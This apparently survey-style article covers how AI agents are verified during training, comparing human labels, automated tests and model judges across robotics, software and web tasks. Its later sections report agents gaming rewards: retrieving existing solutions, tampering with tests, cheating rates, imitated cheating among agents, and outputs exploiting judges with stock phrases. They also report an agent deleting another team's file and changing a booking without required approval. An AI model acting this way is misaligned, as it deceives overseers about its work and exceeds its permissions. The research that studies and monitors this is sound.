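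How the labels were used mattered as much as the size of the fleet. When the 16-robot run sampled successful attempts evenly, without searching for moments that resembled failures, its success rate on phone packing was 64.2%, which was 22.5 percentage points below the full method and 15 below the starting policy.

The researchers also tested their own version of Recap, which reached 75.0% on phone packing. That result is weak evidence of the value of a label, because their Recap run had one round and 458 new attempts, compared with 9,834 for the fleet method.

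Labelling and resetting still took considerable work. During the run the fleet finished 24 attempts a minute. A typical robot started a new attempt every 4.1 minutes and spent 3.2 minutes on it, which left about 0.9 minutes for the label, the reset and any waiting. If one operator was busy throughout each gap, the run took about 150 hours of human work, not counting safety monitoring. Most of that was probably resetting, since the operator had to unpack the box before the robot could pack it again.

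### Why a backflip took 900 judgements and a household took millions

The table puts these studies beside the 2017 backflip. It leaves out demonstrations and other training that came before the feedback.

| Study | Kind of label | Number | Human time | Gain | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, backflip | Comparisons of clips | 900 | Under 1 hour | Learned the movement; no score | One movement |
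| Abramson and colleagues, household | Marks of progress or regression | 5,104,000 on 364,690 sessions | At least 30,400 hours of play, plus marking | 89% success with people | Open instructions and questions |
| Abramson and colleagues, towers | Marks of progress or regression | 121,000 sessions | About 10,000 hours of play, plus marking | Better than people on the tower test | One type of request |
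| Amin and colleagues, T-shirts and shorts | Success or failure | 600 | – | Throughput up 50% | One task |
| Amin and colleagues, espresso | Success or failure, with corrections in 429 attempts | 843 | – | Throughput more than doubled; failures about halved | One task |
| *HELP* | Demonstrated recoveries | 134 to 352 per task and round | Two operators for twelve robots | Success from 20–55% to 80–95% | Four laboratory tasks |
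| *Learning from Fleet Experience*, phone packing | Success or failure | 9,834 | About 150 hours (estimate) | Success from 79.2% to 98.3% | One task with many steps |

If each session counts as one judgement, the household study collected about 400 judgements for every comparison in the backflip experiment. Counting individual marks raises the ratio to about 5,700 to one, but this exaggerates the difference, because adding a mark takes little effort once a rater is reviewing a session, and all the marks in a session concern the same agent in the same house.

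Breadth probably explains much of the rest. The backflip reward had to recognise one movement by one simulated robot, so every comparison was about that movement. The household reward had to relate what the agent saw and did to an instruction that could mention any object, colour, room or arrangement. Picking up the orange duck is progress under one instruction and a mistake under another, so a mark on one instruction may help little in judging the next.

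But the tower experiment suggests that breadth is only part of the explanation. It involved a single type of request, yet its first round alone used 55,000 sessions, about 90 times the number of labelled attempts in the T-shirt experiment.

The starting models were also very different. DeepMind's agent had 71 million parameters and learned from recordings of people playing in the Playhouse. The T-shirt robot began with a model of about four billion parameters, pretrained on images and text, and then trained on a vast collection of robot demonstrations. It could already fold the shirts. Abramson and colleagues expected that building on large pretrained models might greatly reduce the data needed. The later robot studies are consistent with that, although they trained robots for particular tasks and none tested open instructions from people.

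None of these numbers is a minimum. The 900 comparisons were what the researchers used, and Lee and colleagues later taught a simulated robot a backflip with 50. Abramson and colleagues write that more research is needed on how performance depends on the amount of data. They could have trained reward models on 1%, 10% and all of their marks and tested the resulting agents with people. Without such a test, it is unclear whether 50,000 marks would have been nearly enough or whether the agent was still improving at five million.

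## Automated tests compared with human review

A developer can write one automated check that runs code or looks up a booking in a database, then apply it to every later attempt at the task. This saves a great deal of human labour, but the check covers only what the developer thought to test. Some results are harder to check this way. For example, it is hard to write a program that can judge whether a robot has folded a shirt well.

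### Building a check for a software task

Training tasks often start from a bug that a programmer has already fixed. On GitHub, a website where many projects keep their code, a user reports the problem in an issue. A developer then proposes a fix in a pull request, which often adds new tests too. *The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen team, 2026) describes software that turns these records into training tasks. It separates the fix from the tests, restores the project to its state before the fix, and writes a script that runs the tests and returns pass or fail. The script must fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. If it doesn't, an AI agent repairs the script.

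Suppose an issue reports that a calendar program rejects 29 February 2024, and the developer's new test tries that date. The test fails on the old program and passes on the fixed one, so the task is usable. An agent in training then receives the issue and the old program, and the same test grades the agent's submission.

Both trials of the script are necessary, because a test that passed on the old code would reward an agent for doing nothing, and one that failed on the fixed code would reject correct work. But the trials show only that the test distinguishes those two versions of the program. An agent could write a third version that accepts 29 February 2024 but still rejects 29 February 2028, and it would pass this test.

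Each attempt runs in a container, an isolated copy of the project and the software it needs, so one attempt can't affect the next. To prevent leaks, the Qwen team also deletes later changes from the project's history, since these may reveal the fix, and cuts off network access for tasks that don't need it.

### What people still have to get right

Most of the human work in this pipeline comes from people who wrote the issue, the fix and the tests without knowing that an agent would train on them. As a result, the issue and the tests may not match. The Qwen team found instructions that were only a few words long or that referred to private chat discussions. Some tests covered behaviour unrelated to the issue, and others required the agent to reproduce a spelling mistake from the original code.

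To find such tasks at scale, the team built a model judge that explores the project, reads the tests, and assesses whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. The team measured the judge's accuracy against a set of tasks that people had labelled by hand. Its F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases, was 91 to 95 out of 100 for clarity, depending on the set-up, but only 75 to 81 for whether the tests matched the instruction. The best result on matching required showing the judge worked examples and the original fix. Matching is harder to assess because the judge has to work out from the code what the tests cover.

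Faults were much more common in tasks that a Qwen model never solved. A task that a model always fails may therefore be broken rather than difficult, and a person who reads its tests could prevent many wasted attempts. When the team trained a model on filtered tasks, its scores rose on the software benchmarks SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and stayed about the same on SWE-bench Verified.

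### ThinkingBox: checking a company's records

Office work rarely comes with a test suite, but much of it changes a database. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) used this in *One Success Isn't Reliability* to build ThinkingBox, a Microsoft system in which agents handle requests about shop orders, hotel bookings, car insurance and internal staff support. A language model plays the customer or employee. The agent asks it questions, looks up records, and makes changes that must follow a written company policy.

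When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the state it should be in. The verdict *V* multiplies the results of all the task's checks:

*V* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₘ

Each *c* is 1 if the check passes and 0 if it fails, so a single failure makes the verdict 0. An agent that issues the right refund but also opens a duplicate support ticket fails. The order of the agent's actions doesn't matter. Microsoft pointed out when it introduced the benchmark that comparing final states works only if the developers control the starting records and everything that can change them, so every attempt begins from a fresh copy of those records.

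Simpler signs of completion would have made most failures look like successes. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had changed the records at least once and ended the conversation normally. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no error. The database comparison found an unwanted extra change in 43% of the failures.

Li and colleagues then used the verdict as a reward to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on 187 tasks with the group method. They tested it on 507 other tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Its success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8% after 50 updates of 144 attempts each, or 7,200 attempts in total. An older model, Qwen3.6-27B, improved more, from 32.9% to 53.2%, after training on 168 tasks with at most 1,920 attempts. A much smaller model improved from 5.7% to 13.3%. To choose the training tasks, the researchers had each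 model try a larger pool and dropped the tasks it nearly always passed or nearly always failed. The totals exclude these trial attempts.

The trained model also became more consistent. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) reports that the number of tasks Qwen3.8-27B passed on all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. In one task, a hotel guest wanted to switch from a suite to a cheaper room, which required a manager's approval. Before training, the model made the switch without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, but after training it did not change the booking in any attempt.

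People inspected each of the 507 test cases, including the request, the starting records and the expected result. They excluded requests with more than one defensible outcome, because the check accepts only one final state as correct. On 477 of the 507 tasks, the verdict doesn't depend on what the agent told the customer. The check would fail an agent that promised a quiet room without recording the request, but it would pass one that cancelled the right booking and then told the guest it was still valid. Training and testing used the same kind of check, so the nine-point gain doesn't show whether the model's messages became more accurate.

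### T1: credit for each check passed

Long tasks pose a different problem, because a single verdict may follow hundreds of actions. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a Linux terminal, where one attempt could involve more than 300 tool calls. A batch of attempts took hundreds of hours of machine time, and each attempt's pass-or-fail verdict gave at most one bit of information. Their first training run with pass-or-fail rewards never improved on the starting model.

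They switched to a reward based on the number of checks an attempt passed. Unlike the fractional reward used by Mehta and colleagues, this one gives harder tasks more weight. An attempt that passes 9 of 20 checks earns more than one that passes 5 of 5. A second network predicts the expected reward, so the method needs only one attempt per task in each pass through the data.

The original model solved 43.8% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 (about 39 tasks). Supervised training raised this to 49.4% (about 44), and three passes of reinforcement learning over 15,000 tasks raised it to 64.0% (about 57). The new reward may not fully explain why the second run succeeded where the first failed. One of the project's task collections had tests that returned only pass or fail, so the two runs may have used different tasks.

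Partial credit also lets an agent earn reward without finishing the task. Yang and colleagues therefore removed tasks whose tests were too weak to show that the goal had been met, and watched for attempts that grew suspiciously long.

Software generated the tasks by repeatedly extending earlier ones. It added steps to a known solution, rewrote the tests and instructions to match, and kept the task only if the longer solution passed in a fresh container. A language model then audited the tasks, giving the most weight to whether the instructions matched the tests. It could reject a task if the tests included requirements missing from the instructions, because an agent could fail despite doing everything it was asked to do. In its main review, the model accepted 5,902 tasks, rated 3,251 borderline and rejected 5,847. The researchers repaired the instructions of 6,875 tasks and ran the audit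 again.

### When writing a check saves human time

An automated check saves labour only if writing and auditing it takes less time than grading the attempts by hand. The table divides each run's attempts by its number of tasks and assumes five minutes per human verdict.

| Run | Tasks | Attempts per task | Hand grading per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B | 187 | 39 | 3.2 hours |
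| Together AI | 4,500 | 23 | 1.9 hours |
| Mehta and colleagues | 1,700 | 8 | 41 minutes |
| Yang and colleagues | 15,000 | 3 | 15 minutes |

An expert could plausibly write and review a business task in three hours, but could hardly do the same for a long terminal task in 15 minutes. With so few attempts at each task, T1 would have gained little from handwritten checks in a single run, which helps explain why its developers also automated the writing and the audit. But a task reused in ten training runs can justify ten times as much human work, provided the check is still sound after agents have trained against it that many times.

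### Passing the tests without doing the work

An agent can pass a sound test illegitimately, for example by finding someone else's finished solution, and the test can't detect this because it examines only the final code. The Qwen team reviewed attempts by one of its models on training tasks in which the team had already blocked known leaks. Overall, 60% of attempts passed. The pass rate was lower when the agent interfered with the tests or the grading software, which suggests that the blocks had removed much of the benefit of interfering. But in about 4% of attempts the agent retrieved material from an existing solution, and 72% of these passed.

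The team then added a monitor that records the agent's commands, the files it opens and its network use, and compares them with a list of suspicious patterns. During training, a match reduces the reward. An AI reviewer periodically reads a sample of recent attempts and adds any new tricks to the list.

The table shows average results on three software benchmarks. The first two rows come from *The Verification Horizon*, and the third is their sum.

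| Share of attempts | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no suspicious behaviour | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, with suspicious behaviour | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model trained without the monitor had better test results, but far fewer of its successes were legitimate. Its legitimate success rate fell sharply late in training while its overall pass rate stayed high.

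The Qwen team credits the improvement to the quality filter and the monitor together, but it only compares training with and without the monitor, so the filter's contribution is unknown. The way success was measured may also make the improvement look clearer than it is. The same monitor penalised shortcuts in training and identified them in the evaluation, so any kind of shortcut it could not detect would count as a legitimate success. An attempt that used a shortcut also counted as a failure even if the agent could have solved the task without one, so 40% probably understates the first model's ability. Human review of a random sample of the unflagged successes could provide an estimate of how many shortcuts the monitor missed.

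### How often current agents cheat

Reward hacking is also common in some released models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. It gives the share of attempts in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

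Cheating in the tests includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

These rates don't establish why the agents behaved as they did. A low rate might come from better checks during training, a separate effort to discourage cheating, or a model capable enough to finish the tasks honestly. A high rate doesn't establish that the model learned to cheat from faulty tests.

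*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

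Vaid changed what finished models saw without changing their training. The results still show that the same model's cheating rate can vary greatly with its instructions and surroundings, so a rate measured in 25 scenarios may not hold in others.

### Scalability, faithfulness and robustness

The Qwen team judges a verifier by three criteria. *Scalability* is whether it can produce verdicts efficiently enough for training. *Faithfulness* is how fully the verdict reflects the user's actual intent. *Robustness* is whether the verdict stays reliable across varied attempts and as the agent learns to exploit the verifier. The team argues that each familiar kind of verifier falls short on at least one criterion.

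| Verifier | Scalability | Faithfulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | High | Low: cover a thin layer of intent | Fairly high |
| Model judges | High | High | Low: a stronger agent can exploit them |
| Expert reviewers | Low | High | High |

These ratings are broad generalisations. In the team's results, verification rated "fairly high" for robustness still let more than a quarter of attempts pass with suspicious behaviour until the monitor was in place. Whether expert reviewers deserve their high rating for faithfulness depends on how well they agree, which can be measured by giving the same work to tests and to people.

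### What maintainers would accept

The research organisation METR has made this comparison twice. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed tests written by the projects' developers. METR staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found none ready to be merged into the project's main code.

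Only four of the 15 attempts had passed the tests, which is too few to estimate a rejection rate, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects. The reviewers found that all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core function that the developers' tests had missed. The agent's work was unfinished but useful. The reviewers estimated that fixing a passing attempt would take 26 minutes on average, while the original developers had needed about 1.3 hours for a whole task.

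The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used real maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. They were not told which patches came from people.

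The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, the model's adjusted score is 50%. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Across all the issues, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers' standard than under the tests.

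Some rejections concerned style or project conventions. Others involved patches that broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem, which are failures of the task itself. Valid patches that fail the tests seem rarer. Maintainers reviewed a small sample of patches that had failed, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue.

The study doesn't measure the best an agent can do. Each model had one attempt, without the feedback that a human contributor normally receives, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. But the maintainers also didn't count missing tests against a patch, as they normally would. According to Baker's *Passing tests are not enough* (2026), OpenAI argued in February 2026 that what SWE-bench Verified can show is limited by badly designed tests and by contamination, where models have already seen the problems in training.

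The 68% figure also suggests that human verdicts can be unreliable. If the original decision to merge is the standard, the maintainers had a false-negative rate of 32%. The gap *J* between the reward rates for right and wrong attempts could then be no more than 0.68, below the 0.90 of the rule-based mathematics checker in Gupta and Joshi's survey. Most of the disagreement was over finishing touches, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. Projects' standards may also have changed since the original decisions. Still, an agent trained on one maintainer's accept-or-reject verdicts would receive a noisy reward, though it would cover much more of what a project requires than automated tests do.

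### Which tasks suit tests

Automated tests work best when people can say in advance what the correct result is, a program can read the whole result, and software can restore the starting conditions before each attempt. Fixing a function that returns a wrong date meets these conditions, as does changing a booking under a clear policy. A request with several reasonable outcomes is poorly suited to automated tests, because a test for one outcome would fail the others. For software work that fixed tests can't cover, the Qwen team has turned to users' comments and to an agent that inspects the finished code.

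Even on a suitable task, a passing result doesn't show whether the agent reported its work truthfully, whether other people can maintain what it produced, or how it got there. The check can cover some of this. Li and colleagues added requirements about the agent's final message to 30 tasks, and a developer could require documentation or run a style checker. Each addition makes the reward better reflect what the developer wants, but the task's author has to state another requirement correctly, and judging a message usually takes a person or a model.

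People can review a random sample of the attempts that pass automated tests to estimate how many maintainers would accept. If the true share is about half, a sample of 100 would estimate it to within about ten percentage points. At five minutes per attempt, that review would take a little over eight hours, compared with 600 hours to grade all 7,200 attempts in the main ThinkingBox run.

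## Model judges checked against human verdicts

A model judge can grade work that no fixed test covers, such as whether an agent found a suitable hotel on a live website. People then grade only a sample of the attempts to find out how often the model judge is wrong.

### From screenshots to a verdict

The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built at Microsoft Research, judges agents that carry out tasks on websites. The record of an attempt contains the agent's actions and a screenshot after each, so a long attempt may have hundreds of screenshots.

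The judge, which runs on GPT-5.2, first writes a list of success criteria, each worth some number of points. It sees only the task at this stage, because a model that wrote and scored the criteria in one step tended to fit them to what the agent had done. Some criteria are conditional. For example, if the task is to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones, the judge drops the criterion about ordinary blueberries when the screenshots show organic ones in stock.

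Next, the judge rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and keeps the few most relevant to each. An older judge, WebVoyager, shows the model all the screenshots at once. Another, WebJudge, picks a single set for the whole task. Choosing separately for each criterion makes the judge less likely to miss a brief error message in the middle of a long attempt.

The judge then notes what each selected screenshot shows about its criterion and awards points on that basis. If the agent reports that the blueberries are in the cart but the screenshot shows an empty cart, the judge goes by the screenshot. A separate pass checks for things the user didn't ask for, such as an extra warranty.

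The two results are a process score, which is the points earned divided by the points available, and an outcome, which is a pass or fail on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but is stopped by a login page because it has no password can get a full process score and still fail on the outcome.

### How well the judge agrees with people

To test the judge, Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench, a set of attempts with human labels for both process and outcome. In-house experts labelled 140 attempts and outside annotators labelled 106. The comparison uses Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

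*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On the in-house set, the judge's outcome verdict matched the human label 81% of the time. Chance alone would produce about 47% agreement, so *κ* is 0.34/0.53, or 0.64. The table gives the error rates for outcome verdicts.

| Judge | In-house set: false positives, false negatives | *κ* | Outside set: false positives, false negatives | *κ* |
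|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, with GPT-4o | 45%, 24% | 0.31 | 60%, 12% | 0.13 |
| WebJudge, with o4-mini | 22%, 33% | 0.44 | 40%, 12% | 0.26 |
| Universal Verifier | 1%, 32% | 0.64 | 8%, 31% | 0.58 |

The judge agreed with the outside annotators about as well as they agreed with one another (*κ* of 0.53 to 0.57), which is a modest standard because they often disagreed. After reading the judge's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure because the judge had found a problem they had missed. Some of the judge's apparent false negatives were therefore human mistakes, although some annotators may have deferred to the judge.

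The outside set is the fairer test, because the judge's designer had adjusted the judge over three weeks and 32 experiments to agree with the in-house labels. But the published rates imply that only about 17 of the outside set's 106 attempts succeeded, so the 31% false-negative rate has a 95% margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The 8% false-positive rate is based on about 89 failures and has a margin of about 6 points.

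Using a stronger model was not enough to fix the older judges. Running WebVoyager on GPT-5.2 cut its in-house false positives from 45% to 10% but raised its false negatives from 24% to 44%. Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of their improvement in agreement to better criteria. They also had an AI research agent write the judge's instructions from scratch, and it reached about 70% of the expert's quality in 5% of the time. When the agent started from the expert's finished version, it improved the instructions further. All of these experiments reused the same 140 labels, so a little human labelling guided a lot of design work. This reuse risks fitting the judge to those attempts.

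The choice of judge can also change the apparent capability gap between models. On the WebVoyager benchmark, the built-in judge gave GPT-5 a success rate of 90.6% and Fara-7B, a much smaller web agent, 74.6%. The Universal Verifier gave them 71.0% and 37.9%, which widens the gap from 16 points to 33.

### Inspecting what the agent left behind

Screenshots may not show what decides the outcome, such as the contents of a saved file. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that can gather more evidence. It lists the conditions for success and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If any are unresolved, a second model, called the probe, opens the applications as the agent left them and reports what it finds. The judge can use the probe up to twice before it must decide.

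The judge has to learn what to check and when to stop. One task required notes on every slide of a presentation, so a single slide without notes was enough to fail the attempt. GPT-5.4 instructed the probe to compare all the slides and never reached a verdict, while the trained judge looked for a slide without notes and stopped when the probe found one. Another task required the agent to disable the Presenter Console feature. The trained judge specified which menu contained the setting, and the probe found it in two steps. When the probe wasn't told which menu to check, it stopped after nine steps without finding the setting.

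The judge was trained first on a larger model's examples, filtered to those with correct verdicts, and then with reinforcement learning. The reward was highest for a correct verdict reached without using the probe. A wrong verdict received a lower reward if the judge hadn't used the probe than if it had, and reaching no verdict received the lowest reward. The judge could judge each finished attempt only once, because inspecting an application can change it.

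Programs that check the final state supplied the correct verdicts in both training and testing, with no human labels. The results therefore measure agreement with those programs, including where the programs are wrong. Averaged over three benchmarks, untrained judges ranging from a model with 4 billion parameters to GPT-5.4 agreed with the programs 68% to 70% of the time. The trained 4-billion-parameter judge reached 74%. On desktop tasks, the only kind it had trained on, it about matched GPT-5.4, at 82.0% against 81.9%. Its largest lead was on phone tasks, at 77.5% against 64.0%, but that test had only 100 attempts. When it could not use the probe to look, its agreement on desktop tasks fell to 74.1%.

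Wang and colleagues then used the judge's verdicts to train an agent with the group method. They counted how many of 280 tasks the agent solved at least once in four tries.

| Source of the reward | Tasks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 123 | 43.9% |
| Untrained judge | 128 | 45.7% |
| Trained judge | 132 | 47.1% |

On 74 of these tasks, which combined several applications and were not used in training, the agent solved 17 with the trained judge and 13 with the untrained one. The results favour the trained judge, but repeating the training could easily erase a four-task difference.

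### How many labels it takes to check a judge

Checking a model judge takes far fewer human verdicts than grading a training run. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) trained a phone-using agent with rewards from a model judge. They first compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on 296 recorded attempts, 147 at tasks in English and 149 in Chinese. The best of several set-ups gave the judge every screenshot and action, and its verdicts matched the human labels on 90% of the English attempts and 89% of the Chinese ones.

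For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* attempts, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 296, the margin is 3.4 percentage points. For either language alone, it is about 5 points. Halving a margin takes four times as many labels. At five minutes each, 296 labels take about 25 hours, and they give the same margin whether the judge goes on to grade ten thousand attempts or a million.

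But the result applies only to attempts like the labelled ones, which came from an existing benchmark, not from the agent as it trained. Beechey and colleagues also used the labels to choose the best set-up, so its measured accuracy is probably slightly too high.

### Why 90% accuracy can mislead

A judge can be 90% accurate and still be wrong about most of the attempts it passes. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50 of 1,000 attempts, and the judge passes 90% of the successes (45) and 10% of the failures (95). The judge is right about 90% of all attempts, but only 45 of its 140 passes (32%) are correct. A judge that failed every attempt would be 95% accurate but useless for training.

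A pass from the same judge is much more reliable when the agent succeeds more often. At a success rate of 20%, 69% of the judge's passes are right, and at 50%, 90% are. Developers who check a judge on equal numbers of successes and failures, then use it on an agent that rarely succeeds, may greatly overestimate how reliable its passes are.

When successes are rare, the false-positive rate matters most. For an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, 78% of the Universal Verifier's passes would be right at its in-house error rates, but only 31% at its error rates on the outside set. Nearly all of this drop comes from the rise in false positives from 1% to 8%, since the false-negative rates differ by only one point.

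Low false-positive rates are also hard to confirm. The in-house set contained about 60 failed attempts, so a 1% rate amounts to about one mistake at most. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, people would have to label about 300 failed attempts and find that the judge had passed none of them.

### What random errors do to training

An agent can learn even when most of its rewarded attempts are failures, as long as the judge's errors are random. Let *r* be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *a* the judge's false-positive rate and *b* its false-negative rate. This formula gives the average reward for an attempt:

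expected reward = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*r*

The factor 1 − *a* − *b* is the gap *J* from Gupta and Joshi's survey. When *a* and *b* are both 0.1, a success earns on average 0.8 more than a failure. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that wrong answers die out over a training run if *a* + *b* is less than 1 and take over if it is greater than 1.

Experiments mostly support this. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which the verdicts were reversed on 40% of the mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the verdicts were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which the formula doesn't predict.

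The effect of verification errors also depends on which attempts share them. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs. Training with accurate tests raised its score from 0.49 to 0.90. Reversing the test results for a random 10% of groups of attempts barely lowered the final score, to 0.89, while reversing them for 10% of individual attempts lowered it to 0.86. One reason is that an error shared by a whole group reverses all the credit within that group, but the other groups outweigh it, whereas individual errors also scramble the ranking within a group.

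Plesner and colleagues then replaced the tests with model judges, which predicted whether each program would pass. The agent reached 0.87 with a judge of 30 billion parameters and 0.70 with one of 4 billion. These were single runs, but the smaller judge reduced the agent's performance much more than the random errors had.

### Correcting for known error rates

If *a* and *b* are known, rearranging the formula gives a corrected reward:

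corrected reward = (verdict − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

If a judge fails 10% of successes and passes 10% of failures, a pass gets a reward of 1.125 and a fail gets −0.125. The average reward is then 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1 for a success and 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0 for a failure, the same as with a perfect judge.

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) tested this correction on agents for macOS, Windows and Linux. A small model judged each attempt from its final screenshot alone. The researchers wrote 7,560 tasks and set aside a third of them, with labelled outcomes, to estimate the judge's error rates on each operating system. The table gives success rates for agents trained separately on each system.

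| Benchmark | Before training | Uncorrected verdicts | Corrected verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld (Linux) | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

The correction added 5.1 percentage points on average, but it is unclear why it helped. It subtracts one constant from every verdict and divides by another. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that this makes no difference in expectation to this kind of training, though it can affect stability in practice. With the group method, subtracting the average would cancel the first constant, and the second would only change the size of the updates.

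The researchers also trained a single agent on all three systems. The correction could have helped more here, because the judge's error rates differed between systems, but it added only 1.4 to 2.0 points. The larger gains may therefore have come from rescaling the rewards. Training on uncorrected verdicts multiplied by the same factor would test this.

The correction is more clearly useful for measuring success. If the judge in the earlier example passes 14% of attempts, the formula gives (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.8 = 5%, the true success rate. A few hundred human labels can correct a success rate based on many thousands of automated verdicts, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

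### Errors the agent can seek out

The error rates often change during training because the agent's behavior changes. Suppose a judge accepts any attempt that ends with a convincing false confirmation, and makes no other mistakes. If 1% of failed attempts end that way, its false-positive rate is 1%. But these attempts receive the full reward, so training makes them more common. Once half of failed attempts end that way, the false-positive rate is 50%, although the judge hasn't changed. The correction then fails because it still uses the 1% rate.

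In the controlled experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, the damage depended on how often the untrained policy produced a trigger for extra reward and how large that extra reward was. Model judges can have very simple triggers. One judge was susceptible to phrases that usually introduce reasoning, and 94% of the outputs from a model trained against it were "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

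Asking several judges to vote may not help much. According to the survey, nine leading models made such similar errors that their votes were worth only about two independent ones. A judge can also become less accurate as the model being trained improves. One judge that worked without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

Repeated grading errors don't always spread to the model being trained. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on weak software tests that accepted some faulty programs with training on stricter tests. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new problems stayed within a margin fixed in advance. The model had made the same characteristic mistakes before training, and the weak tests rewarded them without making them more common. Close to half of the extra reward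 went to programs with real bugs, but this wasn't visible in the average results.

### Judging whole software projects

In some coding tasks, an agent must write an entire project from a description, and a full set of tests might run to hundreds of cases. *The Verification Horizon* describes an agent that the Qwen team built to judge these projects. The judge turns the description into a checklist, writes and runs its own tests, and gives the project an overall score.

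The team compared these scores with the results of the original projects' test suites on 104 tasks, with up to four attempts at each. Early versions of the judge often read the code without running it. Others tested individual functions but missed that the project as a whole didn't work. Some repaired the code before grading it, or argued that a failed test didn't matter. As the team added instructions against these errors, the share of tasks on which the judge picked the best attempt rose from 58% to 67%. It then fell to 60% under a more detailed set of rules, apparently because the model couldn't follow them all.

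The team then used a judge of this kind to choose training examples. A model learned to imitate attempts by a stronger one, and its benchmark score depended on which attempts it saw:

| Training examples | Number | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.4 |
| Random selection | 9,139 | 21.6 |
| Selected by the judge | 9,139 | 23.5 |
| All available | 19,050 | 24.8 |

For the same number of examples, the judge's selection added 1.9 points. The judge was helpful but not essential here, since using every example did slightly better, though it took more computation.

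This experiment is also an easier test of the judge than reinforcement learning would be. The judge scored a fixed collection of attempts, and the model that produced them never trained on the judge's verdicts. A filter can reject some good attempts and still be useful, as long as it lets few bad ones through. The team argues that in reinforcement learning the judge has to rank attempts consistently and needs regular updates as the agent improves.

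### Cheap verdicts and credible ones

Robotics has the same problem. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 150 verifiers for robots and compared their availability and credibility. Availability is how few resources a verdict takes, how early it arrives and how often one can ask for it. Credibility is how much one can learn about the task from a high score. The verifiers fell into four groups: people, fixed rules, trained models, and signals from inside the robot's own policy or its model of the world. Across these groups, credibility falls as availability rises. For example, reading a robot's confidence in its own action takes almost no resources, but the action can be wrong even when confidence is high.

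This pattern appears broadly in the literature, but studies don't measure it on a common scale. Fixed rules are a partial exception, since a programmatic check can be credible and use few resources when it has access to all the relevant information.

How reliable a verifier needs to be depends on its use. A few errors average out when it filters recorded attempts, but when it supplies the training reward, a single kind of bad attempt that it reliably passes can be enough to ruin the result. All the agreement rates that Wan and colleagues collected came from attempts that nobody had optimised against the verifier.

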